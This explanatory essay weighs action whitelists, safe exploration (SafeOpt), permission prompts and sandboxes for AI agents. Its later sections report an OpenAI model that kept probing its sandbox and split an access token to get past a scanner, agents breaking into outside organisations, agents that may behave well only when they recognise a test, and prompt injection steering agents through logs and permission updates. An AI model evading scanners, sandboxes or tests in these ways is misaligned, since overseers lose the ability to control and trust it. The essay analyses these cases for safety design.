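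Luo and colleagues' first lists were too strict. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action, so it handed control back to the old rule-based controller. When the researchers compared the two controllers, they also found that the old one had taken actions that the AI would have chosen but was forbidden to take. This is an odd loss of usefulness, since people already knew about these actions and used them, but had left them off the list. The researchers worked with Trane to relax the limits, but did not measure how much energy this saved.

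The historical data was also a poor guide to new actions. The old controller followed fixed rules, so the data showed the same few actions repeatedly, and a model trained on it learned to ignore its own actions when predicting energy use. The researchers ended up training only on data the AI itself had produced, though they had about ten times as much from the old controller. The AI used 5% of its decisions to try promising actions it was unsure about. A whitelist of past actions would have prevented this exploration, and people would have learned very little about whether the alternatives were better.

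Inside the corrected limits, the AI found tactics that were not in the rules. It often worked the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could work less, which reduced total energy use. It also learned that the chillers' own temperature sensors read 2°F higher than the master sensor, to which the 45°F limit applied. It therefore set a chiller to 47°F, and the master sensor read exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues reasonably count this as an improvement. But if the master sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour would have made the water warmer than the managers intended, even though the master sensor showed it within the limit.

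There is less evidence of wide use than seemed likely in 2018. According to Phaidra's *Built on operational expertise*, Jim Gao co-founded that company in 2019 to bring AI control to other industrial sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the work by Luo and colleagues as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14–21% from a production data centre in 2025. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) still describes this kind of learned control as at an early stage in large working data centres, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms are ahead of the evidence from deployment. Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, finds that they increasingly use AI for cooling but warns that the reported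 savings are not always comparable. Narrow limits can therefore leave room for large and surprising gains, but the public evidence comes from a handful of sites, mostly in the developers' own accounts.

### Lists of people and lists of actions

Developers restricted their models in a different way in 2026, when the models became good enough at hacking to be dangerous. In September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and the company plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

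The group of testers is a whitelist of people. It lowers the risk that somebody will ask the AI to do harm, but it doesn't limit what the AI may do for the testers, so it gives no protection if the AI goes beyond their instructions. The AI stays just as useful to the testers, but a hospital's security engineer outside the group can't use it, even though it might have found a hole in the hospital's network.

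The public version's refusals work as a blacklist: the model answers unless a request looks like one of the forbidden kinds, so a dangerous request that looks like something else will get through. A whitelist might instead allow an AI only to read a company's code and write a report on its weaknesses. A malicious user could not make that AI attack anything directly, but could use the report to carry out an attack.

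That last weakness may explain why a developer would choose to whitelist people. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or to exploit it, so a list of permitted actions can't easily allow repair and forbid exploitation, and it is simpler to check who is asking. But each of these restrictions covers a gap in the others, and a laboratory could reasonably use all of them.

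### When there is no safe default

Cooling systems can fall back on their old rules, and a security tool can decline to act. Some high-stakes systems have neither option, because people may die if the system pauses. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed a conservative AI that would reject any plan over which its different motivations conflicted. If it found no acceptable plan, it would do nothing or ask for guidance. A commenter objected that a system controlling a moving train has to act many times a second, and that leaving a lever alone is also a decision.

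Byrnes agreed that such paralysis could be dangerous, but thought it was an everyday danger rather than a threat to humanity. People could choose not to put such an AI in charge of trains. Driving a train doesn't require general intelligence, since self-driving trains existed in the 1960s.

He gave a harder case himself. An AI running an electricity grid might have to diagnose a fault that had never happened before and stop a blackout from spreading within a split second, too fast for anyone to approve its response. A strict whitelist would work worst here, because the right response might not be on the list and there would be no time to add it.

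The break-even formula needs adjusting here because it treats the best listed option as safe. Suppose the listed responses fail to stop the blackout 60% of the time. An unlisted response then only needs to fail less often, provided its failures are no worse. But a listed response that fails could leave a city dark overnight, while an untested one might burn out equipment that takes months to replace. There are therefore strong reasons both to allow and to forbid off-list actions on the grid, and the AI would have no time to ask which apply.

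Byrnes answered that people should stay in charge of the grid for longer. In the meantime, AIs that have time to consult people could help them design something better, such as a safer general AI or a special-purpose controller, or people might decide to keep the job themselves. He pointed out that an AI that freezes is not necessarily worse than the present arrangement, since human operators can freeze too.

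This order is sensible, but the objection still holds during the wait. Every blackout that an unrestricted AI would have stopped, but the human operators did not, is a harm of waiting. Byrnes has also described how the wait might end badly. If a conservative AI is too cautious to be useful, its developers will presumably reduce its caution until it is, and the caution that remains may be too weak to keep anyone safe.

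### Many narrow services

If each AI does only one job, people might be able to keep the restrictions and still get general usefulness from the collection. Drexler made the best-known case for this arrangement in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI is valuable for the services it provides, such as translating a text or designing a part, and that a single general agent offers no compelling advantage over a large enough set of services.

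A narrow service can still have broad knowledge. A translation system works better if it knows a great deal about the world, and Drexler argued that such knowledge is compatible with a safely limited task. Developers limit the system's task and the resources and information that enter or leave it.

He addresses the problem of novelty by including a service that develops new services. When people meet a problem that no existing service can handle, they commission a new one rather than wait for an agent to exceed its permissions. Human goals and models of what people would approve of guide its development. In effect, the whitelist grows one whole tool at a time.

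Drexler's approach of commissioning AI services for specific tasks would work well for Luo and colleagues' chillers, where someone can say what the new tool is for. It works less well when the discovery is that there was a problem worth solving, as may have happened with some of OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts, because someone has to notice the need before commissioning a service. Harmless services may also combine into something harmful, just as safe molecular fragments can join into a poison. Drexler wrote that his approach reduces the problem of controlling advanced AI without solving it, and warned that the same services could empower bad actors or help someone build a dangerous general agent.

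He also separated basic research on AI from applications that act on the world. He argued that the research could move fast without people having to approve each step, while applications raise different concerns. The narrow reply depends on a similar division, with the AI free in one place and restricted in another, so it matters a great deal where people draw the line.

### Stakes that cross the line

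The most serious problem with using whitelists only where errors would be catastrophic is that people identify those areas by subject, and a task's subject doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it could cause. A company might classify running a power station as high-stakes work and tidying spreadsheets as low-stakes, though one of the spreadsheets may contain the doses for a hospital's patients. An agent that can write and run programs to tidy a spreadsheet can also write and run ones that do other things, including reaching other people's machines if its computer is online.

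Testing can be unsafe too. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were evaluating had got into the systems of outside organisations.

A few mislabelled tasks can outweigh the gains from freeing an AI on low-stakes work. Suppose a company frees its AI on every task it labels low-stakes, and each task brings a gain of 1. One task in a thousand is mislabelled and actually carries a 1% chance of losing a million. Averaged over all the tasks, the chance of that loss is one in 100,000 per task, while the company would need it to be about one in a million to break even. On average, the company loses about 10 for every 1 it gains.

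One remedy is to restrict what an AI can reach instead of what it works on. This is better than restricting the AI everywhere, which gives up the narrow reply. Equipment at Google's data centre checked each instruction to the cooling system, wherever it came from, and would have worked the same way if the cooling AI had misunderstood its job entirely. The sealed container in the Erdős tests also limited what the AI could reach. Restrictions like these let an AI search very freely, and nobody has to guess beforehand which tasks are dangerous.

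Containment fails when the AI can get out or affect things outside, or when the useful result is itself dangerous, as the recipe for a molecule can be. Many of the services people most want from advanced AI also require contact with the outside world. An assistant that arranges a firm's supplies has to write to suppliers, and one that runs a grid has to operate the grid. The case for narrow whitelists is therefore strongest for an AI with a fixed set of controls and a safe fallback, and weakest for a general agent that has to deal with the rest of the world.

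## Proofs and trials of gradual expansion

A general agent could start with a short whitelist and get a longer one as people learn which other actions are safe. Turner proposed an early version of this approach, in which the agent suggests additions, and Google similarly planned to widen its cooling AI's range. This is difficult because people have to judge an option safe before anyone has tried it.

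### How SafeOpt lengthens its list

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) gives the clearest formal method for gradual expansion. Its algorithm, SafeOpt, is meant for problems such as choosing a therapy, where a bad trial hurts someone. Each option has an unknown score, which the algorithm can estimate only from noisy measurements of the options it tries. It must avoid any option that scores below a safety threshold, h.

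SafeOpt starts with at least one option that people already know to be safe. It models the scores with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every option an estimate and a confidence interval. The interval is narrow near options the algorithm has tried and wide far away from them. SafeOpt also needs a limit, L, on how much the score can change per unit of distance between two options. It adds a new option to its list when some option x already there satisfies:

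lower end of x's interval − L × distance from x to the new option ≥ h

Suppose a known option scores exactly 6, the threshold is 2, and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. An option d units away must score at least 6 − 2d, which meets the threshold when d is at most 2. SafeOpt can therefore certify all options within 2 units without trying them. If noisy measurements only place the known option's score between 5 and 7, the certified distance shrinks to 1.5 units. Trying the same option again narrows that interval, so SafeOpt can add options to the whitelist without trying anything new.

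The algorithm then tries one of the new options. If the option at 2 units scores 5, the algorithm certifies another 1.5 units in that direction. If the option scores exactly 2, the algorithm certifies nothing further. At each step, SafeOpt tries the option with the most uncertain score among the certified options that might be the best or might allow it to certify more.

Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability as close to 1 as the engineers choose, SafeOpt tries only safe options and, after a finite number of trials, finds one within a chosen margin, ε, of the best it can safely reach. Halving ε at least quadruples the number of trials needed for the guarantee.

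The proof assumes that the starting options are safe, that the noise has a known limit, and that the scores follow a fixed function that is smooth enough for the model. It also assumes that L is correct. If the score in the example could really change by 3 per unit, an option 2 units away might score 0, yet SafeOpt would have certified it as safe. Engineers can guard against this by setting L higher, but with L at 4 the first step reaches only 1 unit instead of 2.

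For inventions, it isn't clear what distance should measure. It is easy to say how far apart two settings of a dial are, but much harder to say how far an air conditioner is from a stream running through the living room, or to guarantee that safety changes smoothly between them.

### The far side of an unsafe region

Suppose the options in the example lie along a line and the score drops below 2 between positions 4 and 5, then climbs to 20 at position 14. SafeOpt, starting at position 0, will never reach position 14, because any measurement that certified an option beyond the gap would also certify the unsafe options in between, which are closer. This is true however narrow the gap is and however many trials the algorithm runs. If the best option on the near side scores 7, the usefulness cost is permanently 13. With two or more dimensions, the algorithm may find a way around an unsafe region,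 unless that region surrounds its starting point.

Sui and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that no algorithm with the same knowledge could certify those distant options as safe. They therefore measured SafeOpt against the best reachable option instead of the best one overall. In their tests on randomly generated functions, an ordinary algorithm with no safety rule found better options, on average, than the best SafeOpt could ever reach, but it also tried many unsafe ones.

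*BOATS* (2024), a paper on controlling thermoacoustic oscillations, in which heat and sound drive each other, gives a numerical example where the safe settings lay between 0.5 and 9 and between 12.5 and 15. SafeOpt started in the first range and never reached the best setting, 14. It could have done so if the starting list had included a few points near 14. This is another reason to put many different kinds of examples on a whitelist, although people must already know that those examples are safe.

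A backup controller can also help robots explore safely. *GoSafe* (2021) describes a method that tries controllers outside the certified region and switches to a safe backup if the robot gets into a state that might lead to trouble. It can therefore find separate safe regions that SafeOpt would miss. This works when the danger shows up early enough for the backup to prevent it. A backup could slow a robot arm that starts to swing too fast, but it would be too late to switch to one after a chemical has been released into a river.

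Other successors keep SafeOpt's limit. The goal in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) is still the best option reachable from the safe start. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extends the method to sequences of moves and also requires that the agent be able to get back from wherever it goes. This requirement is sensible for a rover near a crater, but it rules out any plan with a step that can't be undone.

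### Tests on drones and patients

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used a modified SafeOpt to tune a small four-rotor drone. Two numbers determined how strongly the drone corrected its position, and the researchers allowed 10,000 combinations, some of which would have crashed it. The algorithm started from one combination that was stable but flew poorly. After 30 trials, it had found settings that moved the drone a metre quickly and smoothly, and no trial had fallen below the safety threshold. A standard optimizer would have begun with a combination that made the drone unstable, because performance there was the most uncertain.

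The researchers had to set the threshold below the starting controller's score because, as in the worked example, an option that only just meets the threshold can't certify its neighbours. If every trial must be at least as good as current practice, the list can never expand.

Medicine is a harder test. In their 2015 paper, Sui and colleagues ran SafeOpt on recorded data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal-cord injuries, so the algorithm put no live animal at risk. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) then tested a successor, StageOpt, on a patient who was paralysed in all four limbs and had a 32-electrode implant. StageOpt expands the safe region first and then looks for the best option. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, it chose stimulation patterns meant to help the patient grip. It never chose an unsafe pattern,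 and after about 400 trials its patterns did better than the physicians' best choice.

This is good evidence that gradual expansion can find solutions experts would not have put on the list. But it comes from a single patient, and the improvement over the physicians took hundreds of trials to appear. The method also assumed that the patient's response to stimulation stayed the same throughout the ten weeks. Nobody would test an unrestricted algorithm on a patient's spine, so we don't know whether one would have found anything better.

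Expansion takes longer when each option has more parameters. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) found that algorithms like SafeOpt waste trials on parts of the safe region's edge where the best option couldn't be, and that they waste more with two parameters than with one. If covering the range of one parameter takes 10 trials, a grid over two takes 100 and a grid over ten takes ten billion. According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), these methods have succeeded in the real world but can handle only a few parameters. An agent that writes programs or plans experiments has far more choices to make.

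### Asking for permission during a task

Agents that use software tools need a cruder method, since nobody has a reliable measure of the distance between actions such as sending an email and deleting a file. One possibility is to block risky actions until a person approves them. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) measured how much usefulness this recovers.

His system checks every action against a list of permitted resources and types of action, and against the purpose the user declared at the start. It also forbids certain combinations of actions. For example, an agent might be allowed to read confidential documents and to email outsiders, but not to do both in one session. Actions that are hard to undo, affect a lot of data or involve sensitive information also need a person's approval.

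Muruaga tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 pairings of an AgentDojo task with an attack. The task success rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated user gave the approvals.

| Type of work | Unrestricted | Gated actions denied | Approval simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
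| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Chat service | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Approval therefore recovered a little over a third of the loss. It couldn't help if an action also broke another rule. In return, the system gave strong protection against theft. When Muruaga forced a model to make the attacker's tool call, no attempt to send data or money out succeeded, compared with 75% to 100% of attempts without the system.

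The simulated user makes asking permission look better than it would with real people, who take time to answer and sometimes give the wrong answer. But the experiment leaves out the main benefit of expansion. Each approval covers one exact action once, and the list never grows, so an agent that needs the same permission tomorrow has to ask again.

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that the whitelist has to change while the agent is working. For example, an agent trying to find out why a service keeps crashing may discover that the evidence is in a log nobody thought to mention, and it can't tell which other files it needs until it has read that log. A program can fail in too many ways for the user to list every possibility in advance ("if the log shows this, open that"). An attacker who can influence the log could also steer the agent down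 whichever of these branches does the most harm.

The same problem makes it hard to update permissions securely. The agent learns from outside data that it needs a new permission, and that data is where attackers hide instructions. Suppose an agent finds that a billing service has moved to a new address. A simple program can check that the address is well formed, but it can't easily tell whether using it makes sense for the task. A language model can consider that, but the attacker may be able to manipulate the model too. Xiang and colleagues think this weakness affects Progent, one of the defences in the AgentDyn tests, because it gives unfiltered outside text to the model that rewrites its rules.

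Xiang and colleagues propose to show the judging model only a structured summary of the change ("replace this address with that one") and to ask it one narrow question. This gives an attacker much less opportunity to persuade the judge. But the summary may also leave out the evidence that the change is genuine, such as the notice announcing the new address, so the judge may have to refuse good requests or approve them without that evidence. Their position paper includes no experiment that measures how often this would happen.

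They would also bring in a person when the request itself is ambiguous. If a bug report tells an agent to download and run a script, doing so may be the quickest way to reproduce the bug, or the report may be an attack. Xiang and colleagues point out that human programmers are fooled by such requests too. Muruaga describes a later version of Progent that at least reduces the number of questions. It uses a logic program to check whether each rule change narrows or widens the agent's permissions. Changes that narrow them take effect at once, so only those that widen them need explicit approval.

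### How many clean trials it takes

If people can't certify an option from its neighbours, they can try it repeatedly and count the failures. Suppose it fails with probability p, independently each time. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give such a clean run at least 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 30 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 10%. It falls to 1% after 300 such trials and to 0.1% after about 3,000. An option that could lose 999 times what it might gain breaks even at a failure rate of 0.1%. If one trial fails, it takes about 4,700 trials to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

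By this count, the drone's 30 safe trials would prove very little. The researchers could be more confident only because they also assumed that similar settings give similar results. Without such an assumption, people can only become more confident by running more trials.

A strict test will also reject many options that are good enough. An option that fails once in 2,000 trials has half the failure rate allowed by the 0.1% limit, but it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. An option that fails once in 10,000 has about a 74% chance. Requiring a clean record will therefore keep some acceptable options off the list, which makes the AI less useful even when the review process works as designed.

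The trials can be dangerous. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, 3,000 trials will produce three failures on average. That may be acceptable for an agent that books meetings, but if one failure would destroy a power station, the trials have to take place somewhere that a failure does no harm. Trials can also take too long. At one decision every five minutes, the cooling AI would need more than 28 years at a single plant to show that a tactic's risk was below one in a million.

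### When the record stops applying

The 3/n rule assumes that future uses will be like the trials, so it doesn't cover a new kind of action. Sending 3,000 harmless emails is almost no evidence of how an agent would handle payments. If an agent has 20 kinds of action and each needs its own 3,000 trials, the total is 60,000. If people also worry about pairs of actions, as Muruaga does with reading and emailing, testing all 190 pairs would take another 570,000 trials. Novel solutions do worst under this rule because an untried plan has no record.

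Trials can also be too similar. If an agent handles the same invoice 3,000 times, that is closer to one trial than to 3,000. Likewise, the 564 stimulations were all in one patient, so they provide little evidence about the risk to the next patient.

A record can also go out of date, so a whitelist that only ever grows is unsafe when scores can change. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) adapts SafeOpt to changing scores by subtracting an extra allowance for the change. Suppose the score in the worked example could drift by 1 a day. A day later, only options within 1.5 units of the known option could be certified, and after four days only the known option itself could be. After that, even the known option would have to come off the list until somebody tested it again.

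This kind of drift is gradual, but replacing an agent's model may change its behaviour overnight. The new model may be better on average and still fail on something the old one handled well. A cautious company would restart the count with every new model, but then a model might be obsolete before it had received many permissions. A less cautious company would carry over some of the old record, but the 3/n rule doesn't determine how much.

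Clean tests are weaker evidence if the agent can recognise tests. Suppose it recognises 90% of them and always behaves well in those. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean tests are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every test, the 3,000 trials provide no such evidence. Watching the agent in real work avoids this problem, as long as it can't tell when people are watching, but any failures then have real consequences.

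### Judging what nobody could have conceived

With no record to go on, a reviewer has to judge the proposal itself. Suppose an AI makes 100 proposals, of which 10 are harmful. Reviewers who know the field approve 80% of the good ones and 20% of the harmful ones, which means 72 good proposals and 2 harmful ones. The risk that an approved proposal is harmful falls from 10% to 2.7%. But if the proposals are so strange that the reviewers approve half of each kind, the risk stays at 10%. They also reject 45 good proposals, and the review causes delay and creates a false sense of security.

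However, people can often recognise a solution that they couldn't have found. They can check a proof in Lean without being able to invent it. A checker solves the reviewer's problem completely if people can state exactly what they want and a wrong answer does no harm while they check it. Mathematics usually meets both conditions. To check a new medicine this way, people would first have to write down everything they mean by "safe".

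A simulation can stand in for a checker if it includes everything that might go wrong. NASA's engineers could trust their simulation of an antenna because physicists understand radio waves well. The stranger a proposal is, the less reason there is to think the simulator's builders included the effects that the proposal depends on.

A reversible trial needs the least understanding. The physicians in the spinal-cord study didn't have to predict which pattern of 32 electrodes would work, because they could try a pattern, see what it did, and stop. The tenth-century householder could let somebody run the air conditioner for an afternoon and notice that the room was cooler. But a trial is reversible only if people find out about the harm while they can still reverse it, and the householder would not have learned in an afternoon that the refrigerants in many early machines damage the ozone layer.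 Scientists discovered that only after people had been using the refrigerants for decades.

Many proposals that are too risky to try at full scale can be tried at a smaller one first. Drug companies give a low dose to a few volunteers before they give a full dose to thousands of patients, and at each stage the reviewers need to judge only the next step. Like SafeOpt, this approach works only if every step along the way is safe. Some proposals can't be tried at a small scale, such as releasing an organism designed to spread through a wild population, because a few individuals may be enough to start the spread. If people can't check such a proposal or simulate it reliably, a careful reviewer will leave it off the whitelist, even if it would have worked.

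## How permissions widen in deployed agents

Turner wanted evidence of safety before each expansion, but people who use AI agents at work can usually turn off permission requests without it. The requests interrupt them while they are busy with something else. People who widen an agent's permissions because it has earned their trust will probably stop checking the kinds of action that have gone well and keep checking the rest, whereas those who are just tired of interruptions will stop checking whatever interrupts them most.

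### Anthropic's figures for Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and with agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. By default, Claude Code asks before it changes a file or runs most commands, but users can turn on automatic approval for everything. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

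Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in, and that the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests they are building trust.

The interruptions are weaker evidence of careful supervision than they appear to be. Someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but a user can't interrupt in time to stop a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second.

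The rise in automatic approval has other possible explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so, as Anthropic points out, some users may have been setting it up the way they preferred. The figure could also rise without anyone changing their habits if people who approve everything are more likely to reach 750 sessions. The Claude Code data come from one company's product and almost entirely from programming, where people can test the results. Claude classified the tasks and the reasons for interruptions, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations.

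Independent data suggest that users do much of their supervision after the agent has finished. In the Claude Code sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed, users interrupted the agent 3.5% to 5.2% of the time, but corrected its finished work after about 46% of prompts. Correcting work afterwards is fine for code that nobody has used yet, but it can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

### Approval by habit

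Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By itself, this rate is weak evidence that users review carelessly, because if one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they do object when asked about the work itself.

Anthropic also ran an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, who did coding tasks without knowing what the study was about. Partway through, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request on their screens with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so real users might be more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to want human review to look bad,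 because it used the result to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check.

Smaller studies support this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used the "Always Allow" button just to get rid of requests, and only three said they read the requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. A system that learned its permissions from such approvals would be learning from choices that users hadn't really thought about.

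The whitelists that users write are also very broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% that allow any command and another 43% that allow any program in a language such as Python, which it considers nearly equivalent. Such a rule is technically a whitelist, but it excludes almost nothing. Even months of harmless Python tests would not justify a rule that broad.

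People may grant broad permissions partly because narrower ones are inconvenient. *Options, Not Clicks* also tested ConLeash, a system that offers permissions limited in scope and reuses them when a similar action comes up. Participants chose a limited permission 46.3% of the time with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with ordinary requests. A study of sixteen people isn't conclusive, but the result is hard to explain if they had wanted to give the agent broad permissions.

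Inconvenience therefore seems to explain much of the widening, although trust probably plays some part. Widening permissions to avoid inconvenience can be reasonable. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions taken through its public interface were irreversible, and where a mistake is easy to undo, a user may sensibly prefer an occasional mistake to frequent requests for approval.

### What the wider permissions brought

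Users who turn off permission requests accept some risk, so they presumably expect to get more done. Some evidence suggests that they do. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode, in which a classifier rather than the user checks each action, submit about 25% more code changes, though the most productive teams may have adopted it first. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But a more capable agent would need fewer interventions even if nobody gave it more freedom.

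These figures show that people want agents that can work without stopping, but not that the extra freedom led to solutions nobody would have listed, because none of them measures novelty. A hundred routine repairs raise the count of code changes far more than one original algorithm does.

The evidence on safety is also incomplete. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval. Estimating the risk of automatic approval would also require knowing how many sessions used it without damage. In 31 reports, the permission request showed the user the command but not its effect on the files, so asking for permission didn't help.

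In sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Auto mode also still restricts the agent, using a classifier meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. This makes it closer to a blacklist than a whitelist. At most, the comparison suggests that an automatic check can prevent more of this harm than manual approval by a tired person.

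### A workspace instead of a list of commands

Developers can let an agent ask for permission less often, without approving everything, by running it in a sandbox. This is a bounded workspace where the agent can act freely. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code that lets the agent change files only in the current project's folder and connect only to approved servers. The agent asks permission for anything else. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut permission requests by 84%.

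Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, also built a sandbox instead of an extremely detailed whitelist of commands, according to its announcement. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland et al., 2026) reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier one, which counts requests for permission rather than stops. Both figures come from companies describing their own products.

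A sandbox restricts what an agent can affect but, unlike a command whitelist, leaves it free to choose its methods. An agent asked to speed up a slow program can rewrite it in another language or test a thousand variants, even if nobody foresaw either approach, and none of these attempts can alter the company's payroll files. The operating system applies the same limits to every program the agent starts, so a Python program can't do anything outside the sandbox that the agent couldn't. This makes permission to run Python much less dangerous than it is under an ordinary whitelist.

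The limits have to cover both files and network connections. A hijacked agent with open Internet access could send out the user's passwords. If it could change any file, it could alter the system to gain Internet access. Cursor also stops its agents from writing to certain files inside the project, including scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a version of the code. Presumably an agent could otherwise leave a script there that would run later, outside the sandbox.

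A sandbox still makes an agent somewhat less useful, but the loss depends on what access a method needs, not on how unusual the method is. Even an ordinary algorithm needs permission to use a new database, while a strange one can run without permission if it uses only the project's own files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Agents also have to learn where the limits are. Cursor's agents kept repeating blocked commands until its engineers changed the error message to name the limit responsible. The agents then did significantly better on the company's tests.

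Haugland and his colleagues hope to train agents to work in a sandbox, where they can write programs directly instead of relying on a fixed set of tools. Google's researchers removed that freedom when they tested Sapien. A sandbox doesn't make an agent harmless, though. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with any outside connection can still leak whatever it can read, and that one allowed to change a project can still damage it.

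### Surveys of companies

Companies often have security staff who could write a proper whitelist. Yet in a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, covered in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Asked to pick their two main controls, only a quarter chose defining what an agent may do, which put it last. This falls short of rejecting whitelists, because respondents were limited to two choices and one of the more popular ones, containing the agent from outside, may itself rely on a list of what the agent can reach.

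Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made an agent useful, so companies put off restricting the agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." His account supports the inconvenience explanation, but Illumio sells software that restricts which of a company's systems can communicate, so it benefits if customers worry about loose permissions. The publication names no sponsor for the survey and quotes no other outside expert.

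Surveys from other vendors are hard to reconcile. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) found that 94% of security leaders were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% limited agents to the minimum. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that in a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Aembit, which sells access controls, 74% said agents often receive more access than necessary. Differences in wording or in the people surveyed may explain the gap. Both surveys suggest that permissions are too broad, and both sponsors sell products to address that problem.

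Security and data concerns have held agents back even as their permissions have widened. CIO Influence reports a survey by Apono, another access-control company, in which 98% of respondents said these concerns had slowed their agent projects, added reviews or reduced the projects' scope.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an independent survey of developers, notes that people pay less attention to repeated warnings, and that researchers know little about whether developers who give agents more autonomy also check the agents' actions more carefully. If they don't, a survey that finds companies have widened permissions doesn't show whether they had good reason to.

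### Permissions taken back

Operators who whitelist an option on evidence that it is safe should remove it if evidence shows that it is dangerous. In a survey of 900 technology leaders, Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) found that 58% had revoked an agent's access during a live incident. But 17% changed nothing afterwards, and only 6% of those surveyed said they could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. (Gravitee sells software for managing agents.) Permissions can also remain in place after they are no longer needed. Cequence found that companies had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, many of which had left working credentials behind.

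*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a reversal in more detail. It involved a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved an Erdős conjecture about distances between points. OpenAI let some staff use the model under monitoring. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way out.

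In one case, a scanner detected an access token, a kind of password, and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces, rejoined them while its program was running, and wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A whitelist that checks each action separately could easily miss this, since each step might look permitted.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop if it hadn't timed out. OpenAI restored limited access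 and several weeks later had seen no serious evasion.

This is closer to evidence-based expansion than anything in the usage data, because people withdrew a permission, changed the system and tested it before restoring the permission. The evidence was still thin, since the replays covered failures OpenAI already knew about and the company published no failure rates. In August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said the incident had made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards throughout training.

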